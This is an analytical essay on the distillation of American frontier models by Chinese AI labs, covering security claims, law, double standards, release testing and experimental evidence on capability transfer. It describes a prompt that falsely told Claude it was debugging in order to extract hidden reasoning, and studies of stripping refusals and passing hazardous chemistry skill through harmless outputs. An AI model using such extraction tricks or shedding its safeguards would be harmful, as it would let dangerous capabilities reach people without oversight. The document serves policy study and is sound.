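The first three steps are Anthropic's. In its February post, the company names bioweapons and cyberattacks as the dangers and warns that distillation lets such capabilities spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". Kratsios made a similar claim in his April memorandum. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes him as writing that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". His complaint therefore went beyond ideological neutrality, although it is unclear whether "security protocols" includes refusals to help with weapons.

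*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, connects the commercial complaint to the security one. It defines an attack as an attempt to extract capabilities in breach of the provider's terms "without the corresponding investment in research, compute, or safety infrastructure". Safety matters most here, because a company that copies a capability may not have studied how people might misuse it or trained the model accordingly, as a company that develops it slowly has time to do. This is plausible, but it depends on how distillers behave, and a careful distiller could do the safety work afterwards.

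On the fourth step, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (Just Security, 2026) argues that the companies' technical defences have not changed the incentives and will not deter Chinese laboratories. It describes a bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

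Supporters of this approach disagree about how much it would achieve. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, the security agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also wants sanctions, but thinks distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many in Washington would like to believe. He would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, partly because nobody could enforce a ban, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. SCSP, an American policy group that works on technological competition, also warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that benchmarks don't show why the gap between American and Chinese models is narrowing.

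Fedasiuk expects that stopping the attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. If he is right, the argument supports stopping them to delay that progress, not to prevent it. Delay can still be very useful, because if only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw for several months, companies can repair such flaws in that time. But this depends on somebody using the time, and Anthropic and the agencies say little about that when they present the argument.

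The second premise is the least secure. The campaigns that Anthropic has described mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and whether a model that gains those skills also gains weapons-relevant ability needs to be tested.

This view would make compliance much more demanding for a state that had signed a weapons-assistance prohibition. A provider could refuse every dangerous request and still, by selling millions of harmless answers, help a foreign developer build a model that refuses nothing. The state would therefore have to make providers look for bulk collection, verify customers and cut off resellers, as well as refuse dangerous requests. No state could guarantee that every distiller would fail, so the duty would presumably be one of due diligence, which in international law requires a state to take reasonable measures against a harm but not to guarantee that it won't occur.

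### An ordinary technique and an overstated charge

Opponents of this view have little else in common. They include the Chinese Ministry of Commerce and several American developers of open models.

1. Developers everywhere, including American ones, train their models on the outputs of other models.
2. Chinese models owe most of their progress to their developers' engineering, data and computing power.
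3. A provider that sells an answer loses nothing that the law treats as its property when the buyer trains a model on it.
4. American companies have a commercial interest in describing this competition as theft and as a danger to national security.
5. Governments should therefore leave distillation alone and, at most, enforce the existing law against fraud.

The ministry puts most weight on the fourth premise. Its spokesperson objected, in the September statement printed in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, that the United States was "binding the interests of individual companies and capital to national security". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives an economic explanation. American companies spend billions of dollars training a leading model, and their return falls if a competitor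 can offer something similar for much less, so they ask the government to protect the investment. The motive is real, but a company can have a financial reason to say something true, so the ministry would still need to show that the security claim is wrong.

The technical premise has better evidence. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, explains why a distiller still has most of the work to do. Answers from a stronger model give the student model a good start in reasoning, but the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers are of little use because the student would not have written them itself. The difficult parts are building varied tasks, making sure the student can't cheat on them,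 and running the system efficiently.

The researcher also argues that Chinese developers distil because it is cheap and convenient, and would manage without it if American companies cut them off completely. They could apply rejection sampling to their own model's answers, which works but takes more computing power, or they could hire people. Western developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for worked solutions by specialists in mathematics, medicine or finance, and China has plenty of specialists. This argument applies better to imitation than to grading, however, because a closed model that scores the student model's attempts, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek, takes part in the reinforcement-learning stage.

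Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, doubts that DeepSeek gained much from distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and thinks they are extremely unlikely to have been used live in reinforcement learning, because they were spread across so many accounts. He takes MiniMax and Moonshot more seriously. He guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would mean the two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for his own institute's Olmo 3. He says that this much material could meaningfully improve a model, but wouldn't call it a crucial factor in what the Chinese laboratories can do. His position therefore differs from the ministry's, which treats the accusations as groundless.

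Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback for some laboratories. In *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he expects the independent developers to suffer most, since large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have their own data. Xu has also suggested that allowing some distillation might benefit the United States, because laboratories that rely on it won't learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the second premise, because distillation can't keep laboratories dependent if it contributes little.

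### Whether anything was stolen

The claim that nothing was stolen has good support in American law. Sokhansanj considers whether distillation takes anything protected by copyright, patent or trade secret law. Copyright doesn't apply, because distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and the law protects an AI system's answers only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. Patents don't apply either, because learning from an answer doesn't in itself use a patented method. A trade secret must be something its owner makes reasonable efforts to conceal, but a provider shows its ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

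Sokhansanj grants that the trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers obtained what providers do conceal, such as complete reasoning traces, but in July he saw no evidence of that. There is now more evidence that distillers try. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a prompt, taken from Anthropic's September report, that told Claude it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning word for word. This does not establish whether such prompts ever produced the hidden text, which would matter to a court.

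Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A customer who merely breaks the terms of use generally doesn't violate it, but one who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might. He therefore thinks governments should pursue fraudulent access and not create new property rights in model outputs, which he fears would concentrate the industry further.

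This is close to what Fedasiuk proposes, though the two men start from different positions. Lambert's view is also similar. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he says companies should be able to stop people from extracting reasoning they meant to hide, and he wants this conduct called jailbreaking or abuse to protect the reputation of distillation. But he thinks Chinese companies would continue despite penalties, and that badly drafted rules would mainly hurt American academics and small firms that rely on Chinese open-weight models.

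Whether Moonshot stole anything has no bearing on whether K3 would help someone attack a power grid. A lawful customer could assemble the same training data as a fraudulent one, and a model trained on it would be equally capable. Sokhansanj recognises this and treats safety as a separate problem. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities beyond what existing open-weight models already provide. He would accept stronger measures if it does.

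If distillation is ordinary commerce, the provider's state would comply with a prohibition by making sure that its companies' models refused prohibited requests. It would have no further duty to track what foreign customers did with harmless answers. This view is awkward for Beijing, because the more a Chinese model's capabilities come from its developer's own engineering, the more responsibility for them shifts from the American provider of the teacher model to the Chinese developer and the state that let it publish the model.

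### The double-standard objection

China's complaint that Washington condemns in others what it tolerates at home has a solid factual basis. Lambert writes that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, which readers can check in Nvidia's published training data. He says his own institute's Olmo models were trained on the outputs of both open and closed models. Musk's admission about xAI and OpenAI shows that American companies also train on the outputs of closed competitors, and Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources have done so too.

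A more recent example is Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. Tom's Hardware repeats a South China Morning Post report that the company used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the same account and adds that Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling independently, then used Kimi's outputs to begin fine-tuning. The report therefore appears to be correct, but both accounts are second-hand. Neither states how much Kimi-generated data was used, and they don't show that much of Inkling's ability comes from Kimi.

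Another popular example, Composer 2, is weaker because it doesn't involve distillation. The American company behind the Cursor tool made this programming model by further training the published weights of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, rather than by training on that model's answers. Fudan University cites it as a case of Americans distilling Chinese models, but it actually shows how much American companies depend on Chinese open models.

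SCSP's reply to the whole objection is that the key distinction is authorisation. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, likewise notes that Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from Kimi and would not have had one with GPT or Claude. This is a good answer for Inkling and Nemotron, but it works less well for xAI and the start-ups, because the providers' terms applied to them too. According to Lambert, providers had largely not enforced those terms, and he knows of only one prominent case in which a provider restricted a company's accounts before the dispute with the Chinese laboratories. A rule that providers mostly ignored until Chinese companies broke it does look like a double standard.

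The rest of the reply is that the Chinese campaigns were much larger and relied on deception. The ministry has an answer to this too. It complains that some American companies abuse their dominant position by putting broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms in their user agreements. If Anthropic won't sell to a Chinese developer on any terms, the developer can't get Claude's answers honestly. Anthropic says it imposes the restriction for national security reasons. So the question of authorisation depends on whether those reasons are good, which was the original point in dispute.

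Critics also bring up Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, and Fudan University quotes Musk as saying that the Chinese had taken what Anthropic "stole from human coders". In June 2025, by Fudan's account, a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but allowed claims over acquiring and storing pirated copies to proceed. The judge treated training on material separately from how the developer got it, and Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj make the same distinction for distillation. Anyone who applied it consistently would accept training on another model's answers but object to getting them through thousands of false accounts, just as Anthropic paid to settle claims over how it got the books.

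The Just Security article, which treats commercial harm as secondary, replies instead that the US government has its own security interest in keeping extracted capabilities from China's military and intelligence services, whatever the companies have done. This avoids the charge of hypocrisy, since dangerous capabilities can still escape through a hypocritical company. But the argument concerns the Chinese state as a rival, whereas a weapons-assistance prohibition would concern anyone who wanted help with a weapon. Whether the distillation was authorised matters very little to such a prohibition. If Kimi did learn dangerous skills from Claude through false accounts, an American developer could transfer them from Kimi to its own open-weight model without breaking any agreement.

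### Judge the released model by what it can do

This leads to an argument that ignores the teacher altogether.

1. The harm that a published model can do depends on its capabilities, which are equally dangerous with or without a foreign teacher.
2. A developer can reach those capabilities without using a closed model.
3. Publication is the last point at which anyone can withhold the weights.
4. Testers can measure what a model can do without knowing how its developer trained it.
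5. Duties to test a model, and to withhold it if it is too dangerous, should therefore apply at release, and governments should prepare defences against whatever spreads anyway.

The second premise relies on the evidence about reinforcement learning, but there is also another route that doesn't require access to Claude or GPT. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best open-weight models have become strong enough to serve as teachers themselves. As open-weight models improve, restricting access to closed models achieves less.

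Writers who support one part of this argument often reject or ignore another. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written for Just Security by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, comes closest to the common standard. It proposes that the government and American developers write tests, and that any model that passes count as safe, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". Cloud companies and business customers would adopt the standard voluntarily at first, and federal purchasing would follow. The former official estimates that a robust testing programme at CAISI would cost $60 million a year.

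The same article also calls for sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models and for measures to degrade China's AI industry as a whole. The proposed tests cover ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as well as security flaws, so a model could fail because of how it describes Chinese history even if it posed no danger to infrastructure such as power grids. A state that wanted other countries to accept such tests under a weapons-assistance prohibition would have to leave out the ideological tests, because China would be very unlikely to accept them.

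Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes testing AI models before release. According to Clark in *Import AI 465*, American developers would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, and the law would require this once the tests had proved reliable. The body would work with national laboratories on capabilities relevant to national security. Hassabis hopes it could become the starting point for shared international standards, but until it does, it would have no authority over a developer in Beijing.

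Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his newsletter that publishing a model like K3 undercuts most AI policy, which assumes that governments can intervene through a few companies. He expects this to bring many benefits as well as dangers nobody has foreseen. He also cites the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI concluded that defenders have only a short time before today's most advanced cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

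The window is also the best reason to keep some restrictions on distillation. Defenders benefit from every month that open models stay behind, whether that month comes from account checks or a delayed release. But AISI measured the size of the gap, not how much of it distillation had closed, so its figures can't show how many months better account checks would add. Uren's (2026) forecast, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is pessimistic.

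Release-based rules have two obvious difficulties. First, testing can come too late. AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis once Moonshot had published the weights, when a bad result could no longer keep them private. Governments can also delay sharing results. According to the former State Department official, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the findings then stalled inside the Commerce Department for months. Second, strict duties at release could discourage developers from publishing at all. Lambert estimates that if Chinese open models disappeared, a new American one would need more than six months to win a meaningful following. He was arguing against a ban, but an expensive test could have a similar effect on small developers.

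Under this view, the provider's state would meet a prohibition by testing the models its own developers publish and by preparing its hospitals, utilities and software companies for models published elsewhere. It wouldn't be responsible for a foreign student model just because an American company had sold some of the training data. The releasing state would bear the main burden, which makes the argument attractive to Washington in K3's case but less so whenever an American company publishes a model. The rule would therefore protect very little unless the states where developers publish the strongest open-weight models agreed to enforce it.

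### The questions that divide them

Several disputes of fact and law decide how much weight each argument deserves.

- **How much capability passes through the answers?** If students gain little, blocking distillation buys defenders little time.
- **Do weapons-relevant skills pass, and do safeguards survive?** Anthropic's argument requires that dangerous skills reach the student while most of the refusals don't. Better mathematics alone would not be enough.
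- **Can providers and governments stop it?** They would have to shut out distillers who can buy answers from honest customers, and do so without driving those customers away.
- **Can anyone trace an open model to its teacher?** A government that punishes a developer for training on Claude's answers has to prove that it did. A government that punishes fraudulent access, or tests the published model, doesn't.
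- **Which state answers for the student?** The provider's state may have failed to take reasonable measures, or the releasing state may be responsible because it let the developer publish. Both could be true.
- **What could an inspector certify?** A test at release has to establish what the model can be made to do after someone has trained away its refusals, and a model that merely refuses every question on the day of the test may fail that standard badly.

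## How much capability passes through a model's answers

One measure of how much a student learns from its teacher's answers is the share of the gap recovered. Write B for the student's score before distillation, A for its score afterwards, and T for the teacher's score on the same test. Then

share of the gap recovered = (A − B) / (T − B).

Suppose a student model solves 40% of a set of problems and its teacher solves 90%. If the student solves 60% after training on the teacher's answers, it has gained 20 of the 50 points that separated them, a share of 40%. A share above 100% would mean that the student had overtaken its teacher.

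The formula counts every improvement during training, including any that the student would have made with other material, so a large share means little without a comparison to a student trained on such material. Suppose an identical student trained for just as long on textbooks and reached 55%. The teacher's answers then account for only 5 of the 20 points. Using 55 instead of 40 as the starting score lowers the share to 5/35, or about 14%.

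### Small students and hard problems

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an open Meta model with about three billion weights, on the outputs of three closed models. They tested each copy on GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The closed models' reasoning traces were only summaries, because providers hide the full reasoning. For comparison, they trained one copy only on questions and final answers, and another on the full reasoning traces of an open model with seven billion weights.

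| What the student trained on | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |
| Full traces from the open teacher | about 57 | 15.17 |

The open teacher scored 87% on GSM8K and 62% on MATH, so its student recovered about 65% of the gap on GSM8K but only 23% on MATH. Even 23% is generous, because the share falls to about 8% when measured from the copy that had trained on final answers. Allouah and colleagues do not report the closed models' own scores. If those models would solve 95% of both sets, their students recovered just over half of the gap on GSM8K, and the models' traces closed only 1% to 6% of the gap on MATH that remained after training on final answers.

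The GSM8K result probably overstates how much arithmetic the student learned. A model of this size that solves fewer than one in a hundred primary-school problems is most likely failing to write out its working or to put its answer in the expected form. Training on about 5,000 worked solutions would correct that quickly. On MATH, the student may have been held back by the open teacher's limit of about 1,000 tokens, which is short for a competition problem.

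The choice of teacher made surprisingly little difference. The student scored slightly higher on GSM8K when trained on a small open model's outputs than when trained on those of any of three much stronger commercial models. The small model's complete traces may have made up for its weaker mathematics, or the student may have reached its own limit, so that no teacher could have improved it much.

*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with a stronger open teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and a student of 1.5 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The student trained on teacher solutions that reached the right answer. The shares below, calculated from the paper's scores, are approximate because the student had two worked examples in its prompt before training and none afterwards.

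| Test | Student before (%) | Student after (%) | Teacher (%) | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.7 | 71.1 | 94.2 | 58% |
| AMC 2023 | 19.1 | 35.0 | 91.1 | 22% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.7 | 24.8 | 66.9 | 18% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 49.8 | 13% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 67.5 | 6% |
| Average score | 15.5 | 29.0 | 73.9 | 23% |

The share is largest on the primary-school problems and smallest on the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, partly because errors accumulate. If a student gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it solves a five-step problem 77% of the time but a fifty-step problem only 8% of the time. A teacher that gets each step right 99% of the time still solves the fifty-step problem 61% of the time. A student can therefore come close to its teacher on single steps and remain far behind on long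 problems. Imitation also gives the student little practice at recovering from mistakes, because it learns to continue the teacher's working but in the test has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

He and colleagues add that small models have difficulty learning from long reasoning, and they tried to adapt the material to the student. The teacher wrote each solution in pieces, with several versions of each piece, and the student kept the version to which it assigned the highest probability. The average share rose from 23% to 33%. The method required a preliminary round of training on about 3,000 of the teacher's solutions, without which the student did no better than under ordinary distillation. Still, how much a student gains evidently depends on its developer's choices as well as on the teacher.

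The same study comes close to the textbook comparison. After the preliminary round, one student attempted more problems on its own and trained on its correct attempts. Its average score reached 24.3%, compared with 29.0% for the student that imitated the teacher. With 3,000 of the teacher's solutions and its own work, it thus made about two-thirds of the imitating student's improvement. This supports the Zyphra researcher's claim that a developer that lost access to closed models could fall back on rejection sampling from its own model, though performance would suffer somewhat.

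### Resembling the teacher without its skill

In classical distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, found that a student can match them closely without gaining the teacher's skill. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model, on GSM8K, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. The fine-tuned copy served as the teacher and the original model as the student. They then varied what the student could obtain from the teacher.

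| What the student received | GSM8K score (%) | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text and no teacher | 7.4 | 8% |
| The teacher's likeliest next tokens, with scores, throughout the questions | 8.8 | 12% |
| The teacher's scores for every possible next token throughout the questions | 26.9 | 56% |
| 2,000 worked answers from the teacher | 43.0 | 96% |

By the study's measure, the student that received every score closed 99% of the difference between its own probabilities and the teacher's, but it acquired only 56% of the skill. It had learned to predict the next word of a question as the teacher would, but its training included none of the teacher's solutions. The student trained on worked answers matched the teacher's probabilities much less closely, yet was almost as good at the problems.

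Nie and colleagues measured the 99% match on Wikipedia text, so the two models may still reason differently about mathematics. The result is still bad news for a provider that hides its probabilities but sells worked answers, because on short programming tasks the student recovered about 45% of the gap from probabilities and all of it from the teacher's answers.

The 96% is close to a best case because the student and teacher had the same architecture and the same starting weights, and the teacher's extra skill came from fewer than 7,500 training examples. An American company's lead over a Chinese one has no such simple origin. Nie and colleagues say that recovery between model families and between models of different sizes remains an open question. Recovery figures can also overstate what the student learned from the teacher, since the student in the first row "recovered" 8% of the gap with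 no teacher at all.

### Larger students

Kimi K3 has almost a thousand times as many weights as the Llama student. Experiments on small models can show that a student model learns more from worked solutions than from final answers, and that a weak student gains least on the hardest problems. They can't show how much of a model's capability a frontier developer would recover from its answers.

DeepSeek's own work on R1 is better evidence of how a student model's size affects what it can learn. In 2025 the company fine-tuned several existing open models on the same set of about 800,000 examples, most of them involving R1's reasoning, and tested them on the 2024 AIME. A student with 1.5 billion weights solved 28.9% of the problems, one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and one with 32 billion solved 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%. The smallest student started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same model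 He and colleagues used, but theirs was trained on far fewer examples and solved only 7.1%. Some of a small model's apparent limit therefore comes from too little training material.

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning without R1's answers, and that version solved 47.0%. Relative to that baseline, distillation closed (72.6 − 47.0) / (79.8 − 47.0), or 78%, of the gap to R1. This is the strongest published evidence here that a capable student can gain much on hard problems. However, DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its complete reasoning, while a customer of a closed model usually gets a summary. The two versions also differed in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the teacher's answers.

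The share of the gap that distillation closes also becomes unreliable when the student already scores close to the teacher, as a frontier developer's model might. If the student scores 85% and the teacher 90%, a gain of three points closes 60% of the gap. On a test of 30 problems, one lucky answer adds more than three points, so a large share may reflect a trivial improvement.

None of these experiments trained a student on records of agents' sessions, or used a closed model only to grade a student's attempts. Anthropic alleges that Claude has been used in both ways, and results from mathematics are a poor guide to either. An agent's record shows the student how the teacher recovers from failures, which might help keep the student's errors from accumulating. Grading avoids the mismatch between the teacher's working and the student's, but a score contains far less information than a solution.

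### How much text the campaigns collected

Without an experiment on the models in dispute, both sides have relied on the volume of traffic. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges but not their length, so any estimate must assume one. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, the three companies together would have collected 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002%.

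| Assumed tokens per exchange | All 16 million exchanges | As a share of V3's pretraining | DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges | As a share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion | 0.05% | 75 million | 0.0005% |
| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2% | 300 million | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.1% | 1.5 billion | 0.01% |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 2.7% | 3.75 billion | 0.03% |

The last two rows use the ends of the range that Lambert guessed for MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic's September total, which covers more companies, is nearly 200 million exchanges. That comes to about 400 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens per exchange, or about 5 trillion at 25,000. The higher figure is about a third of the tokens used to pretrain V3, so the comparison depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange.

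These percentages compare the teacher's answers with pretraining data, but a distiller would normally use the answers in post-training, when a few thousand good examples can change how a model works. Nie and colleagues' student model needed 2,000 answers to close almost the whole gap in one narrow skill. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 75 times as many, which is too many to dismiss, though a narrow skill in a tiny model is far easier to transfer than general ability in a large one.

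The volume of exchanges, whether high or low, does not show how much capability was transferred. An agent typically resends the whole conversation with each new request, so a session of 50 commands produces 50 exchanges that largely repeat one another. A developer who requests 16 attempts at each problem and keeps the best one discards the other 15. 10,000 variations on one request may teach a student model little more than the first 1,000 did. To judge the effect, an outsider would have to know which answers were used in training, how the developer selected them, and what the student model could already do.

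### What the lag of open models shows

American officials often treat the small gap between Chinese and American models as evidence of distillation. The gap is fairly well measured. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

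The four-month estimate comes from a lenient rule. For each day, Emberson and Edwards took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. They also warn that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that American companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on LessWrong, likewise concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. But it also cautions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and that poor hosting can lower the scores and make the gap look larger.

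Estimates of the lag on cyber tasks are similar or somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the separate tasks but did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not the most capable even when it was new. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put the lag on offensive cyber tasks at about 5.7 months. Epoch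 AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model.

The gap also varies by subject, which a single lag figure doesn't show. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5. It slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, but on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

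One would expect a short lag from competent Chinese developers whether or not they relied on distillation. With distillation, they would have to wait for a closed model to appear, then collect its answers, train on them and test the result, and a few months would be enough. Without it, they would still read the same research, start from similar open models and learn from their competitors' products what is possible. According to Epoch AI, open models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. That period began almost two years before the earliest campaign in the security agencies' advisory, so a short lag doesn't require such campaigns.

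The trend since then is weak evidence for either side. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from three months to four, while Anthropic reported increasing suspicious traffic. One might have expected the lag to shrink if distillation were the main reason for the narrow gap, but American companies may have improved faster in the same period, and without distillation the lag might have grown to eight months. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks shrank over roughly the same period. Neither organization measured what would have happened if the Chinese developers had lost access to closed models.

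Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about distillation from Kimi K3's results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* infers from K3's high rankings that any distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models at cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

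Neither inference is strong. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student came within about seven points of R1 on a hard competition, so a high score doesn't rule out extensive distillation. Weak cyber skills could mean that Moonshot copied answers on other subjects, that it never trained much on hacking, or that long sequences of commands are difficult for every developer who is catching up. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled" and guesses that it is six months behind overall. That seems reasonable, but no published measurement yet supports a specific estimate of how much it was distilled.

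### An experiment that would settle it

The missing evidence is a comparison between two copies of the same large model, one trained with a closed model's answers and the other without them. Both copies should get the same prompts and the same amount of computing. The second copy should train on good substitutes, such as correct answers from an open model or from its own attempts, because a developer that lost access to the closed model would use those. Both should then go through the same reinforcement learning, because any early advantage from the closed model's answers might disappear or grow during that stage. The final tests should use private problems, because distilled answers could include material from public benchmarks.

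The result would be most useful to governments if it were converted from points into months. Under Epoch's stricter rule, open models trail closed ones by 8 points, or about six months, which works out to roughly 1.3 points a month. If the copy trained on the closed model's answers finished 4 points ahead, distillation would be worth about three months, and stopping it would give defenders at most that much extra time. If the copy finished half a point ahead, they would gain less than two weeks.

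The basic version of the experiment need not be expensive. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so training a similar model on another 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the number used in that run, should cost on the order of $12,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, buying the answers would cost $320,000. Reinforcement learning, repeat runs and staff would add far more, but a government testing body could afford the experiment and, with a provider's permission, run it. The experiment could include agents' records and grading, which existing studies leave out.

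Chinese developers probably have some of this evidence already. Companies that train large models routinely compare sets of training data on smaller trial runs before choosing one. Moonshot could support its claim about K3's architecture by publishing such comparisons, but it has not. A developer's sudden loss of access to closed models can serve as a rough substitute. The reported delay to Z.AI's flagship is one example, but the new American chip rule threatened the same model at the same time. To separate the two causes, an observer would need several developers that lost access while their chip supply stayed the same.

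## Whether weapons-relevant skill passes and safeguards survive

Most distillation experiments measure mathematics and programming, but a weapons-assistance prohibition concerns much narrower skills. Distillation would undermine the prohibition only if the student model both improved at something it covers and complied with requests for help with it. A student might gain a dangerous skill and still refuse to use it, or it might lose its refusals but have little dangerous knowledge.

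### What a refusing teacher still sells

A provider's safeguards block most direct requests for help with a weapon, so a developer who gathers answers in bulk gets few about weapons. The developer mainly collects scientific explanations, working programs and records of agents completing long tasks. Whether this material is dangerous depends on how much prohibited tasks have in common with permitted ones.

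The skills needed to repair software overlap heavily with those needed to attack it. An agent that repairs software reads unfamiliar code, guesses where the fault lies, runs a test and revises the guess, and most of an attacking agent's work is much the same. Filters have trouble separating legitimate requests from malicious ones because a company testing its own network makes many of the same requests as an intruder. General knowledge also helps with hazardous chemistry and biology, but the model's advice leads less directly to harm in those fields because somebody still has to carry it out in a laboratory.

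*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model closed roughly 40% of the open model's gap to an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry. This is the most direct evidence that a model that refuses dangerous requests can still pass some dangerous skill to another model.

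The 40% figure is based on written answers to eight tasks, which nobody tested in a laboratory, so it doesn't measure how close the student came to a weapon. Another language model did most of the scoring. Human specialists who compared pairs of answers on four of the tasks agreed with that model's preference 88% of the time, which is fairly good. But when the researchers planted serious mistakes in good answers, the scoring model lowered the score for only about half of them. One wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure, so an answer could score well and still be useless. The main comparison used models from 2024, so the share may be different for current ones.

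Evidence from biology supports the same conclusion. Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research institute. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. But she calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path to an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent, and could fail at any of these stages. She also says nobody has a good way to test the risk from beginning to end.

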